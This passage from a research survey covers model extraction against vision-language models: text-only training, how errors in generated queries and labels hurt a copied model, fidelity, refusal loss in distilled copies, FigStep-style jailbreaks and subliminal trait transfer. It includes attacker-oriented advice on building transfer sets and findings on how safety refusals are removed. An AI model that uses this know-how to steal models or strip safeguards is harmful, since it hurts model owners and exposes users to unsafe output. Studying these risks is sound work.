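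*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) applies a similar idea to pictures of text. Multimodal models given a problem as a picture of text wrote much shorter answers than when given it as ordinary text, and often skipped the reasoning. Training a model on its own reasoning about the ordinary text, paired with the picture, substantially narrowed the gap between the two formats. This works because the text and the picture have the same content, which is rarely true of a photograph and its caption.

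### Replacing the image with text

Developers can also leave images out of this stage of training, because models such as CLIP give an image and its caption similar vectors. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) explains that a language model can learn to reconstruct a caption from CLIP's vector for that caption. In use, the model receives CLIP's vector for an image instead. The two kinds of vector still differ systematically. Researchers call this difference the *modality gap*, and they commonly reduce its effect by adding random noise to the text vectors during training.

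The labels here are not blind in the derivation's sense, because the training data contains no unrelated image for the copy to ignore. Text-only training can build on the link between words and pictures that the encoder learned earlier from real images and captions, but it can't replace that link.

*Learning to Prompt with Text Only Supervision for Vision-Language Models* (Khattak, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) used the link to improve CLIP as a classifier. GPT-3 wrote descriptions of what each class looks like. The researchers then added a few vectors to short phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and trained these vectors to bring CLIP's vector for the phrase closer to its vector for the description. The training used only CLIP's text encoder.

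The method, called ProText, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 70.2% after training on descriptions of ImageNet classes. Averaging the vectors of the GPT-3 descriptions, with no training, reached 69.6%. Training helped more on ten other data sets, where average accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. The best competing method, trained on 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class, averaged 66.3%. The quality of the text also mattered. Descriptions from Alpaca, a weaker language model, were often noisy and gave 67.1% on ImageNet, less than the 68.5% from a fixed list of 80 simple phrases.

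Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Only Data Synthesis for Vision Language Model Training*, trained a full vision-language model on text alone. Language models wrote 1.2 million captions and turned 471,000 of them into questions and other tasks. The researchers encoded the captions as vectors, shifted the vectors to reduce the modality gap, and used them in place of image vectors. The resulting model, Unicorn-8B, received real images only in testing, when the researchers subtracted the test images' average vector from each image's vector to better match the training data.

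Unicorn-8B scored 71.3% on the ScienceQA questions with images, which Yu and colleagues present as comparable to models trained on real images. But text-only GPT-4 scored about the same on questions of this kind, so the result is weak evidence that Unicorn-8B can interpret images. Its score of 60.0 on MMBench is more convincing, because models without access to the images do badly on that test. On GQA, which has detailed questions about objects and their relations, it scored only 25.2, compared with 64.2 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The researchers say it struggles with positions and with reading text, and attribute this to remaining differences between the shifted text vectors and real image vectors. Captions may also be part of the cause, since they seldom specify exactly where objects are.

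A much simpler method is to print the description on a blank white image and train on that. This sends the text through the image encoder and preserves its full wording. Yamabe and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives, using the same descriptions for each. The table gives the average score over the seven question sets, all tested with real images.

| Model | Before training | Plain text | Generated pictures | Printed text | Real images |
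|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 39.9 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 43.6 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 69.8 | 77.1 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 45.6 | 58.5 | 60.4 | 72.3 | 74.4 |

Printed text had the best average of the three substitutes for every model, and gave between 61% and 92% of the improvement that real images gave. Printing 6,218 descriptions took 40 seconds on ordinary processors, while generating pictures from them took almost 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

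Some of this improvement probably has little to do with vision. Qwen2.5-VL's score on OK-VQA rose from 43.9 to 61.8 with plain text and to 61.6 with real images, so the model may mainly be learning what kind of answer scores well on the test. The descriptions also came from a model that had seen the correct answers, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker could achieve with text alone. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the new examples from 1% of the data, printed text raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on OK-VQA to 55.6 but lowered its score on ScienceQA to 64.2.

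Yamabe and colleagues point out that their method can't reliably teach a model a visual concept it doesn't already have. The printed words "blurred outline of the left lung" are useful only if the model can recognise such an outline in an X-ray. An attacker copying a specialised medical model would probably need to teach the copy many such concepts, which would require real images or the victim's answers.

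## How accurate must the generated data be?

Generated queries can be badly wrong and still help an attacker, because the victim model supplies the answers. Errors in the training labels do more harm, particularly when the same mistake recurs for the same kind of image. Most measurements come from text-only models, image classifiers and ordinary training of vision-language models, so it is an inference that they apply to copying a vision-language model.

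### Four kinds of error

An attacker who generates data can run into four kinds of error. The source of the labels determines whether each error ends up in the copy's training labels or affects only the choice of queries.

| Error | Example | Affects only the queries | Enters the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image doesn't show what its prompt says | The prompt asks for a diseased leaf and the generator draws a healthy one | If the victim labels the image | If the prompt supplies the label |
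| The image lies outside the victim's domain | The attacker sends a photograph of a mushroom to an X-ray model | Always | Never, but the victim's answers may all be alike |
| The victim answers wrongly | The leaf service calls a diseased leaf healthy | Never | Always |
| The oracle's text is false | A helper model describes an enlarged heart that the image doesn't show | If the text only guides the choice of image | If the text becomes the label |

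In StolenLoRA, a generated image that does not match its class name gets a wrong label only when the selective version of the attack uses that name as the label without querying the victim model. The simpler version always uses the victim's answer as the label.

An attacker's images can be closer to or further from the victim's domain. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by whether the images come from the same distribution as the victim's training data, the same field but a different distribution, an unrelated field, or no real source.

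The victim's mistakes lower a copy's accuracy but not its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the victim. In ADA-Steal, the oracle's false text never entered the labels, whereas any false details GPT-4 generated went directly into LLaVA's training data.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a transfer set covers ten classes and 30% of its labels are wrong at random, spread evenly over the other nine classes. Among many similar pictures of cats, 70% are then labelled "cat" and about 3.3% are labelled as each of the other classes. Training with cross-entropy moves the copy's probabilities towards these frequencies. The copy becomes less confident, but "cat" remains its top answer.

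The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let $k$ be the number of classes, $\eta$ the share of wrong labels, and $p_j$ the probability that the correct label for an image is $j$. The probability of finding label $j$ in the transfer set is

$$\tilde p_j = (1-\eta)\,p_j + \frac{\eta}{k-1}(1-p_j) = \frac{\eta}{k-1} + \Big(1-\frac{k\eta}{k-1}\Big)\,p_j$$

The classes keep their order as long as the factor in front of $p_j$ is positive, which requires

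$$\eta < \frac{k-1}{k}$$

With ten classes, the most probable label stays on top until 90% of the labels are wrong. With two classes the limit is 50%.

This condition rests on strong assumptions. Every image must have the same chance of a wrong label, and the wrong labels must fall evenly and independently on the other classes. The copy also needs enough data to learn the frequencies, and must not memorise individual labels. The amount of data needed becomes a problem well before the limit. With 30% of labels wrong, the right label leads each wrong one by 67 percentage points, but with 80% wrong, it leads by only 11. Random fluctuations in a frequency shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a lead one sixth as large takes roughly 36 times as many examples.

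Systematic errors break the condition at much lower rates. Suppose 60% of cat images are labeled "dog" and every other label is right. If the ten classes are equally common, only 6% of all labels are wrong, but a well-trained copy will call every cat a dog because that is the most frequent label for cats, and more data with the same errors will only make it more confident. The right label must be the most frequent one for each kind of image, and the overall error rate does not show whether it is.

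Errors in generated data are often systematic. A classifier confuses things that look alike, an image generator fails on particular subjects, and a language model without access to the image describes what such images usually contain.

If the victim model outputs "no finding" for every unfamiliar image, a copy trained on those outputs will learn to do the same. CheXagent's repetitive reports on photographs came close to this. "No finding" might be correct for a photograph of a mushroom, so a transfer set can have no false labels and still be useless because it lacks examples of the answers the attacker wants to copy.

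### Nonsense questions to language models

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested how much sense a query needs to make. They copied text-only models built on BERT, a public language model from Google. Some queries were random sequences of words. Others used text from Wikipedia, with random changes for tasks that need two pieces of text. For finding an answer in a passage, they made each question from random words in the passage, with a word such as "what" in front and a question mark at the end.

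| Task | Queries | Victim | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence (SST2) | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 9,427 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |

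The yes-or-no result is weaker than it looks, since always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, the copy reached 72.7%. The researchers estimated that this attack, the largest, would cost about $516 at commercial prices.

People could make little sense of the transfer set. Three annotators answered 20 questions of each kind, all questions on which five separately trained victims agreed. The annotators exactly matched the victims' answer on 23% of the Wikipedia-based questions and 22% of the random ones, compared with 77% of the real questions. The copy could still learn from these pairs because the victim answers nonsense questions by some of the same rules it uses for real ones.

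Across all queries, agreement between the five victim models was 90.4 F1 on real test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia-based questions and 41.2 on random ones. Many answers to nonsense queries therefore depended on chance differences in how each victim was trained. Queries on which the victims agreed produced clearly better copies than the same number of queries on which they disagreed. An attacker with access to only one victim can't sort queries this way, but Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement between copies instead.

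The attack also relied on what BERT had already learned about language. When the researchers trained a smaller network without pretraining, it scored 79.5 F1 on SQuAD using real questions with the victim's answers, but 58.9 using Wikipedia-based questions and 55.9 using random words. An attacker copying a vision-language model can also start from a capable public model, but that doesn't make all nonsense queries useful. Random noise, for example, worked poorly in the chest X-ray attack.

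A further experiment resembles the "no finding" example. The researchers trained a victim on SQuAD 2.0, in which a third of the questions have no answer in the passage and should be labeled unanswerable. This victim labeled 97.2% of the random questions unanswerable. The copy trained on its responses scored 70.9 F1 on unanswerable questions but only 26.6 on answerable ones, where the victim scored 82.1. With Wikipedia-based questions, the victim labeled 78.6% unanswerable, and the copy scored 67.6 F1 on answerable questions.

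The victim model mostly rejected these questions correctly, so the poor result came from the imbalance in its answers. Krishna and colleagues point out that an attacker can discard some of the unanswerable queries. An attacker copying a radiology model could likewise discard most of the reports that describe a healthy chest, as long as enough others remain.

### Queries that miss part of the real domain

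Even if the victim labels every generated image, the copy may do badly on kinds of real image that the generator never produces. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, analyse this problem for binary classifiers, assuming that the same rule labels generated and real images. An attacker who has the victim label everything meets this assumption if the victim's answers are treated as the true labels.

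The favourable case is one in which the generator covers everything that occurs in reality. Suppose no kind of image is more than $M$ times as common among real images as among generated ones. If $A$ is the set of images on which the copy and the victim disagree, then

$$P_{\text{real}}(A) \;\le\; M\, P_{\text{generated}}(A)$$

If $M$ is 5 and the two models disagree on 2% of generated images, they disagree on at most 10% of real ones. The theorem also bounds the part of the error due to limited training data. This bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. The actual error may shrink much faster.

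If real images include a kind that the generator never produces, no finite $M$ exists and the guarantee no longer holds. A copy could match the victim on every generated image and be wrong on all the real ones the generator missed, and no amount of generated data would reveal this. The same failure is possible even if the generated images look almost exactly like real ones, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can behave differently on images with traces of a generator.

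Odunlami and colleagues used four image generators to make 32,200 counterparts to real ImageNet photographs. They deliberately built a classifier that mislabeled at most 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the real ones. Across a varied set of ordinarily trained classifiers, however, those that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones.

The researchers also prove a more reassuring result for cases where both the model's predictions and the correct label probabilities change only gradually between similar images. The extra error then depends on the share of real images that lie too far from any generated one. An attacker without real images can't measure that share or do the careful testing on real data that the researchers recommend.

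### False answers in multimodal training data

Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, measured the effect of using false text as training labels. They used 100,000 examples to train a LLaVA-1.5-type model built on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. Before training, GPT-4o replaced a chosen share of the answers with false ones that would seem plausible to someone who couldn't see the image. For example, it changed "broccoli" to "lettuce" and "no" to "yes".

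| Training data | Average score on 11 tests |
|---|---|
| 100,000 correct examples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 correct examples | 59.3 |
| 40,000 correct and 60,000 false examples | 39.1 |

Leaving out 60,000 correct examples lowered the score by 2.4 points, while adding 60,000 examples with false labels to the remaining 40,000 lowered it by another 20.2. An attacker who has good reason to think a label is false should therefore discard the example, even if that makes the transfer set much smaller.

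With half the answers false, the damage varied widely between tests.

| Test | Type of answer | All correct | Half false |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (whether an object is present) | yes or no | 84.3 | 62.9 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | word or short phrase | 59.2 | 41.9 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | word or short phrase | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| MMBench (general abilities) | multiple choice | 66.9 | 63.8 |
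| ScienceQA, questions with images | multiple choice | 75.5 | 74.0 |

The condition for random errors may explain part of this pattern. If half the yes-or-no answers are false, the labels carry no information about which answer is right. If half the answers to four-choice questions are false, the right letter still appears 50% of the time, against about 17% for each wrong one if the errors are evenly spread. But GPT-4o chose plausible false answers, so the errors were far from random. Only one of the ten training collections was multiple choice, which may also have limited the effect on multiple-choice tests.

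Gou and colleagues consider the damage superficial. In one experiment, they kept 60% of the training answers false but left one type of question uncorrupted. The model did about as well on that type as a model trained only on correct answers. In another, they switched off 1.4% of the weights in the model that had scored 39.1, and its score rose to 57.1. The model had evidently kept much of its ability to answer correctly. This repair would be hard for an attacker to use, because the researchers chose which weights to switch off by comparing the model with one trained on correct data.

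A second repair needs no outside source of correct data. The researchers asked the trained model whether each training answer was correct, then trained it further on the examples it rated most likely to be correct. When they set the cut-off to keep a quarter of the correct examples, over 90% of the selected answers were correct. With half the training answers false, this further training raised the average score from 49.1 to 60.2. Selecting examples by the model's ordinary training loss, a common method for noisy labels, reached 54.7. The self-check did not work for a model built on a language model with half a billion parameters.

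An attacker could use the self-check to clean labels written by an oracle. If the attacker applied it to the victim's answers, it would tend to remove the victim's mistakes along with any other false statements. The copy might become more accurate but would reproduce less of what makes the victim distinctive.

Gou and colleagues inserted their errors deliberately, whereas Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, studied unintended errors in LLaVA's training data. Using automatic image-recognition tools, they estimated that 28.1% of sentences mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, 36.0% gave a false relation between objects, and 33.7% gave a false property such as colour. These figures are approximate because the tools also make mistakes.

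Many of the invented objects were things that usually appear with the objects in the image. A description of an empty road might mention a car because roads often have cars on them. These errors are systematic, so a model trained on them can learn to report a car whenever it recognises a road.

To remove the errors, Yu and colleagues turned each statement in a description into a question and put it to several vision-language models. ChatGPT deleted the statement if the models' answers mostly disagreed with it. This reduced the estimated share of sentences that mentioned an object not in the image from 28.1% to 8.3%. The researchers then trained two models on the original and the cleaned data, and had them describe 500 other photographs that people had annotated in detail.

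| Sentences that mention an absent object | Original data | Cleaned data | Cleaned data with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.0% | 19.6% | 16.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 32.6% | 22.2% | 19.3% |

The added examples placed objects that models often invent in scenes where those objects rarely appear, to weaken the learned association. Cleaning the data also raised both models' scores on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions, so the models had not become more truthful merely by saying less. The cleaning method requires running vision-language models on the images, and an attacker who has such models could use them to write the labels from the start.

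### Generated pictures and real ones

When an attacker uses the prompt as the label, the quality of the labels depends on the image generator. Research on training classifiers without a victim gives some idea of the cost. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, trained classifiers on pictures that Stable Diffusion and two Google generators had drawn of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test loss $L$ fell with the number of pictures $D$ roughly as

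$$L \propto D^{-k}$$

up to about 4 million pictures. The exponent $k$ was clearly smaller for generated pictures than for real ones, so each doubling of the data helped less.

The researchers attribute this mainly to subjects that the generators couldn't draw correctly. For some classes, more generated pictures barely helped because the generator kept drawing the wrong thing, but for others they improved the classifier faster than real pictures did. Generated pictures were also competitive when real ones were scarce, and sometimes better when the test images, such as sketches, were very different from ordinary photographs.

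Fan and colleagues also trained versions of CLIP on captions paired with real photographs, generated pictures or both. The table shows their average accuracy on 15 sets of real images.

| Captions | Generated pictures | Real photographs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

The gap varies widely by subject. With 371 million captions, the model trained on generated pictures scored 79.6% on pet breeds, against 88.8% for the model trained on photographs. On traffic signs, it scored 20.6%, against 42.8%. By that scale, the benefit of adding generated pictures to real ones had almost disappeared.

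Generators that make better-looking images do not necessarily make better training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 open image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a classifier on each generator's images and tested it on real photographs. The newer generators followed prompts more closely, but when the prompt was only a class name, classifiers trained on their images tended to be less accurate. The researchers found that newer generators produce a narrow range of attractive images that lacks much of the variety in real ones.

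Detailed prompts helped, but the researchers wrote theirs by having a language model describe real training photographs, and they acknowledge that someone without such photographs couldn't do this. Texture remained a weakness even with these prompts. Classifiers trained on generated images came closer to matching those trained on real photographs when they saw only shapes than when they saw only tiny patches of each picture. This could matter for an attack on the leaf service, since spots and discolouration are largely a matter of texture.

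Part of the decline may come from the experimental settings. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used one low value for guidance, the setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt, but Fan and colleagues had found that the best value differs between generators. Still, an attacker can't assume the newest generator will produce the best training data.

These studies overstate the problem for an attacker who has the victim label the pictures. If a generator draws the wrong fish, the victim's answer corrects the label, leaving only the gap in coverage. StolenLoRA's selective version is still partly exposed to wrong labels, because it accepts some from the prompt. When Wang and colleagues lowered the confidence required to accept a prompt's label from 95% to 50%, accuracy on indoor scenes fell from 82.61% to 78.81% with the victim's base model and from 65.07% to 60.90% with a different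 one. Raising it to 99% also reduced accuracy, to 81.19% and 61.72%. They did not report how many of the accepted labels were wrong, so the results don't show what error rate the attack can tolerate.

### Variety against accuracy

An attacker often has to give up some accuracy to get more variety. Fan and colleagues compared 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance, generating 1.3 million pictures with each. They measured accuracy by how well a strong classifier recognised the intended classes, and variety by how widely the pictures' feature vectors were spread. More guidance made pictures easier to recognise but more alike. As guidance increased, classifiers trained on the pictures improved at first and then got worse. They did badly whenever the pictures were too hard to recognise or too alike.

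The best balance between recognisability and variety differed between individual classes and the whole collection. Within a single generator setting, classes with more recognisable pictures benefited more from additional data, while variety within a class made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues caution that their measure of variety is noisier for a single class than for the whole collection.

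For text, the kind of variety the attacker adds matters. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model write several short captions and one detailed paragraph for each of 500,000 images. A second model scored the paragraphs for faithfulness to the image, and the first model rewrote those that scored below 5 out of 10. The researchers then trained the text encoder of BLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and measured how often it ranked a correct description first for a photograph.

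On Flickr30k, a collection with short captions, the original caption alone gave 54.0%. Adding five generated captions, which reworded the same few facts, gave 53.7%, while adding the paragraph instead, which contained new facts about the image, gave 56.6%. Ghazanfari and colleagues did not vary how many of the descriptions were false, so their results don't show how much error the longer text could contain before it did harm.

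False content seems to do more harm in labels than in queries. ADA-Steal depends on something like the assumption that varied data close to the victim's domain is enough even if its content is false, since its oracle invents findings for photographs that contain none. The experiments with nonsense questions support this assumption for queries, where a false premise does little more than waste a query, but not for labels. Gou and colleagues' false answers were varied, plausible and attached to real images, and the model did far better without them.

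Errors can also become more common when a model learns from generated text. LLaVA's data mentioned an absent object in an estimated 28.1% of sentences, and MiniGPT-4 did so in 35.0% after training on it. Cleaning the data lowered these rates to 8.3% and 19.6%. The comparison between data and model is rough because the researchers checked them in different ways on different images, but it suggests that a model adds its own mistakes to those it learns.

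Odunlami and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and others, which found that repeatedly training models on earlier models' outputs erases the rare cases in the original data. A single extraction adds only one such step, but the victim model may itself have learned from another model's text, as LLaVA did from GPT-4's. Its copy would then be two steps away from human-written text.

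## Does a copy that scores well behave like the original?

A copy can agree with the victim on most test inputs and still behave differently in ways that matter. Fidelity measures only how often the two agree on the kinds of input in the test set, not where they disagree. Researchers have found that equally faithful copies can differ on individual cases, and that a copy can answer harmful requests more readily than its victim. A copy can also pick up traits that nobody could find by reading the victim's answers. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and text-only models.

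### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose two rivals each copy the leaf service, which answers "healthy" or "diseased", and test their copies on the same 1,000 photographs. Each copy matches the service on 950 of them, so both have 95% fidelity. Because there are only two possible answers, the copies agree with each other whenever both differ from the service. If both differ from it on $s$ photographs, they disagree with each other on $100 - 2s$.

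| How the two sets of 50 exceptions overlap | Shared exceptions | Photographs on which the copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 50 | 0 |
| By chance | 2.5 on average | 95 on average |
| Not at all | 0 | 100 |

A copy's disagreements with the original may be concentrated in one kind of image. If 50 of 1,000 test photographs show grapevines, a copy could disagree with the original on every grapevine and still score 95%.

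Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, measured how much copies of similar fidelity can vary. They trained one victim model per data set and copied it with two attacks, including Knockoff Nets. Training thousands more copies would have taken a lot of computation, so they made variants of each copy with dropout, which switches off a small random share of a network's units. They made 5,000 variants, or 500 for the text model, at each of ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%.

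Three of the data sets contained US census records for predicting whether a person earned over $50,000, had a job or had stayed in the same home for a year. Three others contained medical images, and one contained sentences from financial news, which the model labelled by sentiment.

The researchers report two main measures of disagreement. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single variant differs from the reference copy. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one variant differs from the reference copy.

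| Data | Fidelity to the victim | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | mostly above 85% | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | above 94% | 28–65% | 4–5% |
| Same home | above 94% | 40–100% | close to 0% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | about 96% | 30–74% | below 4.4% |
| Financial sentences | 92–94% | 14–32% | – |

*Ambiguity and discrepancy are for dropout of up to 3%, except for chest X-rays, where they cover up to 10%.*

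A case counts as ambiguous if just one of 5,000 variants differs, so ambiguity can be high even when each variant rarely differs. If each variant independently changed one answer in 1,000, the chance that at least one changed a given answer would be $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or 99.3%. The "same home" results look much like this, with ambiguity of up to 100% and almost no discrepancy.

Discrepancy is a better measure of what an attacker would get. On the chest X-rays, no variant differed from the copy on more than 4.4% of images, so two variants could differ from each other on at most 8.8%. On the income task, the choice of variant could change the prediction for up to one person in ten. On the income and employment tasks, that choice also changed how differently the model treated Black and white people.

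These variants are slightly altered versions of one copy. Copies that attackers train separately may differ more, especially on unusual inputs, where Jagielski and colleagues measured much lower fidelity. Neither study included a model that writes text about images. A copy of such a model can differ from the original in many more ways, since two medical reports can give the same main finding but different sizes, positions or next steps for the patient.

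### Does the copy refuse what the victim refuses?

Ordinary test sets contain few harmful requests, so a high score on them is weak evidence of whether a copy will refuse one. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested this on Meditron-7B, a text-only medical language model. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical collections, then made a copy by training LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the harmless question-and-answer pairs. They gave harmful medical requests to Meditron-7B, the copy and the original LLaMA-3, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers.

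| Model | Gave a substantive answer, 50 handwritten requests | Unsafe answers, 50 handwritten requests | Unsafe answers, 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (victim) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before training | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Copy | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The classifier judged 33 of the victim's answers to the handwritten requests unsafe, and 43 of the copy's. Its verdicts on the two models differed for exactly ten requests, so the copy was unsafe wherever the victim was, and on ten more. The copy was probably less safe because the harmless questions used to build the transfer set gave the victim little reason to refuse, leaving few if any refusals to learn from. These queries, too, missed part of the real domain. More data did not help, as copies trained on 5,000 and 10,000 pairs gave unsafe answers to 76% and 86% of the requests.

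The victim was not very safe to begin with. It declined to give a substantive answer to 86% of the handwritten requests, but the classifier judged only 34% of its responses safe. At least 52% of its responses must therefore have counted as both declining and unsafe, which casts doubt on one of the two measures.

The copy's fidelity is also doubtful. Jahan and Sun claim "strong fidelity", but the copy's answers had a lower BERTScore against Meditron's (0.416) than the original LLaMA-3's answers did (0.495). The copy was slightly closer to Meditron when measured by sentence-vector similarity, at 0.348 against 0.320. Jahan and Sun cite a BERTScore of 0.541 between the copy and Meditron in their discussion, but their detailed results give that figure for the copy and LLaMA-3. The experiment supports the claim that training on harmless answers can weaken a model's safety better than it supports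 the claim that a close copy loses its victim's safety.

The researchers also did not train LLaMA-3 on the same questions with answers from another source, which would have shown whether Meditron's answers were the cause. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind for ordinary distillation in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained small text-only models on harmless instructions, either with reference answers alone or with a larger model's probabilities as well. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from two standard tests.

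| Small model | Test | Before training | Reference answers alone | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |

Further training on harmless data weakened refusals with or without a teacher, and distillation clearly weakened them more only in some cases. The format of the training text also mattered. The researchers trained these models on text with the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. When they left the markers out during distillation, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by only 3 points instead of 35.

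Deliberately collecting refusals may not give an attacker a safe copy either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained models on a teacher model's responses to make them harder to trick, but the models became less safe. The paper suggests that safe answers on borderline subjects may themselves weaken refusals, and that narrow training makes a model forget what it learned earlier.

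### Refusals to image prompts

A direct test would copy a vision-language model that refuses harmful image prompts and check whether the copy refuses them too. The available evidence is less direct. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a text-only teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safe behaviour into its initial training. The student, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had already learned to refuse harmful prompts by training on VLGuard, an image safety dataset.

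The student initially complied with none of the harmful VLGuard prompts, whether or not it had been trained with the teacher's help. After both versions were trained on school science questions, compliance rose to 33.3% in the version without the teacher and to 8.8% in the version with it. The teacher had never processed an image, but it seems to have made the student's refusals to image prompts more durable. However, the version with the teacher also received further training on VLGuard, which may explain part of the difference.

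This method needs more access than an attacker usually has, because the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for every token. In a text-only experiment, Shang and colleagues also trained a student on text that the teacher had written, which is closer to extraction. That student was safe at first, but after training on mathematics problems it complied with 15.5% of harmful requests. The figure was 5.2% for the main method and 14.2% for ordinary safety training without this teacher.

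Further training can also weaken refusals to image prompts. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. On tests designed to get around refusals, the reasoning models' rate of harmful answers was about 11.5 points higher on average. On FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the image as text, the rate rose from 55.8% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 84.8% for LLaVA-CoT, a model built on it. It barely changed for MM-Eureka, from 71.4% in its base model to 72.2%. The comparison doesn't separate training on another model's answers from other kinds of reasoning training, so it can't show the effect of extraction alone.

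The loss of safe behaviour may be partly reversible. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) argues that reasoning training doesn't fully erase this behaviour, and reports that guiding the first few steps of a model's reasoning usually restores it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

A copy may fail to learn refusals, but it can also learn more than its training data appears to contain, an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original demonstration, a 2025 study by Alex Cloud and others. The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model and was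 never told to love owls, but it often came to favour them too.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, set out how it could happen. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and $\delta$ the change that the numbers cause in the student. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot\Delta$$

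Suppose $\Delta$ has length 1, and $\delta$ has length 0.2 with a component of 0.15 in the teacher's direction. The squared distance between the student and the teacher falls by $0.30 - 0.04 = 0.26$, from 1 to 0.74. The student has moved closer to the teacher overall, including in the part of the change that created the love of owls. The argument shows that transfer is possible, but not that every set of numbers will push the student that way. It also assumes that both models started from the same weights.

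Cloud and others concluded that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. Later work has found weak exceptions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small language models on numbers generated by one another. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely to name the teacher's animal than any comparison student was.

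| What teacher and student share | Share of successes | Median gain among successes |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A copy may inherit the victim's traits if it starts from a closely related model, even if not the same one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that two versions of OLMo 3, one for ordinary answers and one for reasoning, represent such traits in partly compatible ways, but models from different families do not.

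Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of small LoRA additions. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, close to the 8.9% before training. Feng and colleagues reply that full training can also transfer a trait but needs far more data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a fully trained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA additions. Attackers often choose LoRA because it is cheap, as Jahan and Sun did.

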